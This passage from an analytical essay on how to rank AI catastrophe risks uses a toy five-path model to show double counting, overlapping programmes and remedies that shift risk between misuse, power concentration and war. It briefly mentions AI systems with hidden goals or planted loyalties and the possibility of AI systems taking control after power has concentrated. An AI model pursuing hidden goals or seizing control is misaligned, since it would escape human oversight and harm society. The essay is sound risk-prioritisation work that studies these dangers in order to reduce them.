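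| Path | No programme | Halve attacks | Halve dictatorships after attacks | Both of these | Restrict access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Attack, then dictatorship | 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Direct power grab | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Fear, then war | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Other war | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 12% | 9% | 10% | 8% | 11% |

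Halving attacks removes 3 percentage points, halving dictatorships after attacks removes 2, and restricting access removes 1. We calculated these reductions without a sorting rule, so relabelling the direct power grab as misuse would not change any of the totals.

By contrast, someone who looked only at the separate categories could badly misjudge the programme that restricts access. If we count every path, the programme lowers misuse from 6% to 3%. Concentration stays at 9%, because the fall in dictatorships after attacks offsets the rise in direct power grabs. The sum of the three categories falls from 19% to 16%, so the programme seems to remove 3 points of risk when it removes 1.

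The value of a programme also depends on which other programmes are in place. Halving dictatorships after attacks removes 2 points if it is the only programme, but 1 point once another programme has halved attacks. Restricting access can even increase the total risk. Suppose DNA screening has already halved attacks, and restricting access would halve them again. That would remove another 1.5 points, but the extra power grabs would add 2, so the total would rise from 9% to 9.5%.

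Even a ranking of programmes can lead people to a bad decision, because two programmes may prevent some of the same catastrophes. Suppose that inspections of data centres would remove 1.5 points by halving the number of wars that start from fear. If every programme costs the same and a charity can afford two, it might choose the top two on the list, which are halving attacks (3 points) and halving dictatorships after attacks (2 points). Together they remove only 4 points. Halving attacks and paying for inspections would remove 4.5, because those two programmes don't overlap.

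Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, makes the related point that choosing from the top of a priority list doesn't generally give the most benefit when programmes' successes are uncertain and correlated. For example, suppose two programmes would each remove 3 points, but only if the same treaty holds, which has a 50% chance. A third would remove 2.8 points and has a separate 50% chance of working. The treaty-dependent pair has a higher expected benefit than a mixed pair, 3 points against 2.9. But it also has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, compared with 25% for the mixed pair, which a cautious funder might well prefer.

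Cox recommends choosing a whole portfolio of programmes at once, as an investor does with shares. Keisler and Linkov, in *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, similarly criticise traditional methods for looking at sources of risk one at a time, or for combining them in simplified ways, such as "simple addition".

### Remedies that lower one risk and raise another

Restricting access is a small step towards full power concentration, which might prevent great power war and reduce misuse. 80,000 Hours treats these possible benefits as an objection to its work on power concentration.

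80,000 Hours replies that there are other ways to manage these risks, including regulation, international coordination and better technical safeguards. If so, we may not need to concentrate power to reduce war or misuse, though how convincing this is depends on how well the alternatives work. The reply leaves open whether concentrating power would also reduce these risks.

Its reply about competitors becoming more reckless along the way is stronger, because we would have to live through that dangerous period first and would get the benefits only if somebody ended up with all the power.

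80,000 Hours also points out that many measures against power concentration reduce other risks. For example, audits that look for hidden goals in an AI system can uncover loyalties that somebody planted as well as goals that nobody intended. Its other example, sharing advanced AI more widely, is less clear. Sharing would reduce differences in power and help people defend themselves, and 80,000 Hours says it needn't increase misuse if the safeguards are good enough. In the five-path model, sharing that halved direct power grabs would remove 1 point of risk. But attacks are involved in 6 points, so the benefit would be gone if sharing made attacks a sixth more common.

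80,000 Hours is uncertain about the overall effect but still recommends work on power concentration. It asks the people who do this work to keep the other risks in mind and try not to increase them.

A remedy for one risk can worsen another, even within the same category. 80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for government officials to do so. Suppose companies and officials each account for 1 of the 2 points of risk from direct power grabs. If oversight halves the risk from companies and raises the risk from officials by half, the total doesn't change. A ranking with a single entry for power concentration would not show that some of the risk had shifted from companies to officials.

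Alignment techniques that make misuse more likely create a similar conflict, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that they don't have to do this in principle. They recommend several measures to reduce the risk of misuse, especially good governance. So the conflict between two goals may come from current methods, and better methods might remove it.

### What else could we rank?

The simplest alternative is to rank catastrophes by their final harm. This avoids double counting as long as each catastrophe has only one ending. A war that killed a billion people and left a dictator ruling the survivors would have two endings. Martin mostly avoids this problem because he considers only existential catastrophes, and extinction would leave no one to rule. A ranking that included less severe catastrophes would need a rule for such cases.

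Ranking risks by final harm shows which outcomes to fear, but it can be a poor guide to which programmes would reduce risk most. In the five-path model, misuse ranks last by final harm, at 2%, yet halving attacks removes more risk than any other programme we considered, because attacks so often lead to other harms.

We could rank whole causal paths instead. Chin models each of six kinds of AI risk as a hazard that leads to an event and then to harm. In the biological case, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents, the event is the release of such an agent, and the harm is mass injury and death. This kind of model helps us see where we could intervene, such as by limiting what the tool can do or, later in the path, by making the resulting pandemic less severe.

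The method works less well for war. Chin describes the hazard as a destabilised relationship between states, and says that almost anything could then trigger war. The useful measures therefore have more to do with diplomacy than with how companies build AI.

Chin models one scenario for each of six kinds of risk and analyses each independently, though he acknowledges that real risks are more interconnected. He imagines an AI race that leads an authoritarian government to use AI-driven hacking to attack a rival's autonomous weapons. Paths like this make separate rankings difficult, but he doesn't describe this one in detail in any of his six models.

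Covering such combinations would take a lot of work. Even if misuse, concentration and war each occur at most once in a path, they can form 15 sequences: 3 with one category, 6 with two and 6 with three. Chin's six risks can form 1,956. Most of these sequences are probably too unlikely to matter, but somebody has to decide which to leave out.

Engineers have long used both kinds of analysis. The National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) describes criticality analysis, which ranks the parts of a system by importance. This method deals mostly with equipment and leaves out human activity, interactions within the system and failures that share a cause. For example, if a hospital keeps its main power supply and its backup generator in the same basement, an analyst who looks at each separately might consider both very safe, but one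 flood could disable them together.

The same National Academies Press report also describes event trees, which start with one failure and trace the sequences of events that could follow. We did something similar with the attack that may or may not end in dictatorship. But engineers can test generators and record how often they fail, while nobody has comparable records of AI-enabled attacks or the dictatorships that might follow them.

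Ranking paths prevents double counting, but the order still depends on how we divide them. The most likely path in the model is the attack that leads to dictatorship, at 4%. If we split it equally into attacks with viruses and attacks on power grids, each would have 2%, and the war that starts from fear would rank first at 3%.

A third possibility is to rank shared causes. Suppose ending the race between Norland and Estia would prevent a quarter of attacks and half of the wars that start from fear. That would remove 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 points of risk, as much as halving attacks. A ranking of only misuse, concentration and war would omit the race.

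This shared cause is worth taking seriously because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, many of the dangers on their list need social solutions, such as an agreement between China and the United States that gives the loser of a race less reason to start a war. Governments can't speed up negotiation and legislation at will, and a race leaves less time for both.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) accepts that the way we divide harm into categories is partly a matter of convenience. We could count disinformation spread on Monday and on Tuesday as two harms, but it wouldn't be useful. He argues that several harms from AI could together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality may cause unrest, false information may prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong, and one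 emergency may use up the resources needed for the next. He points out that Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.

Suppose a pandemic alone would kill 1 million people and a cyberattack alone would kill 10,000, but the two together would kill 3 million because hospitals couldn't treat the sick. If one analyst assumes there will be no cyberattack and another assumes there will be no pandemic, their estimates add up to 1.01 million and leave out nearly 2 million deaths. Separate analyses can therefore miss harm as well as double-count it.

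Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales mentions that dramatic accidents with AI might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms. He leaves such cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go very badly, not to estimate how likely that is. If he is right about the main interactions, though, protecting society's ability to respond would reduce several risks at once. He tentatively suggests focusing on that and on power concentration. AI could concentrate power directly, and that concentration could become a catastrophe in itself and make it easier for AI systems to take control later.

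The most important shared causes may be vague. "Society's ability to respond" includes hospitals, courts, newspapers and trust between neighbours, so putting it at the top of a list wouldn't tell a charity what to pay for. Shared causes also overlap. A race may weaken society's ability to respond, and if we add the risk from both, we are double counting again.

Each alternative requires different information and judgments.

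| What we rank | What we have to estimate | What we have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Final harms | How likely each ending is | How many deaths would be as bad as losing political freedom |
| Whole paths | How likely each step is, given the steps before it | How finely to divide the paths, and which to leave out |
| Shared causes | How much each cause affects every danger | Which causes are specific enough to act on |
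| Programmes | What each would cost and how it would change every path, alone and combined with others | How to compare different harms, and how much uncertainty to accept |

Comparing programmes is best for funders, because it is closest to the decision they have to make. It also needs the most information, and for AI catastrophes most of that would be guesswork. A long calculation could make the guesses look more reliable than they are. A rough comparison of a few programmes that considers how they help or hinder one another is probably more useful than a precise-looking score for each of a hundred.

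### When a separate ranking is sound

A separate ranking can still be a good starting point for people who haven't yet decided what to work on. It is sound if its author states the sorting rule, doesn't add up the figures, and discloses how the categories depend on one another.

Anyone who ranks these risks should state their rule for classifying a catastrophe that fits two categories, as Martin does with a series of questions about how each scenario ends. They should also say whether another reasonable rule would change the order. If it would, the honest result may be two rankings or a statement that the order is unsettled.

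If a reader needs the total risk, the author should estimate it separately or subtract the overlaps. A ranking without numbers, like 80,000 Hours' list, makes it harder to add up the risks by mistake, but also makes the overlaps harder to see.

Disclosing dependence means saying how much risk the categories share and whether work on one is likely to increase another. For the five-path model, an author could write:

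- If we count every path, concentration has 9%, misuse 6% and war 4%.
- Concentration shares 4 points with misuse and 3 points with war.
- The total risk is 12%.
- Sorting by first cause would put misuse ahead of concentration.
- Restricting access to AI may reduce attacks but make power grabs more likely.
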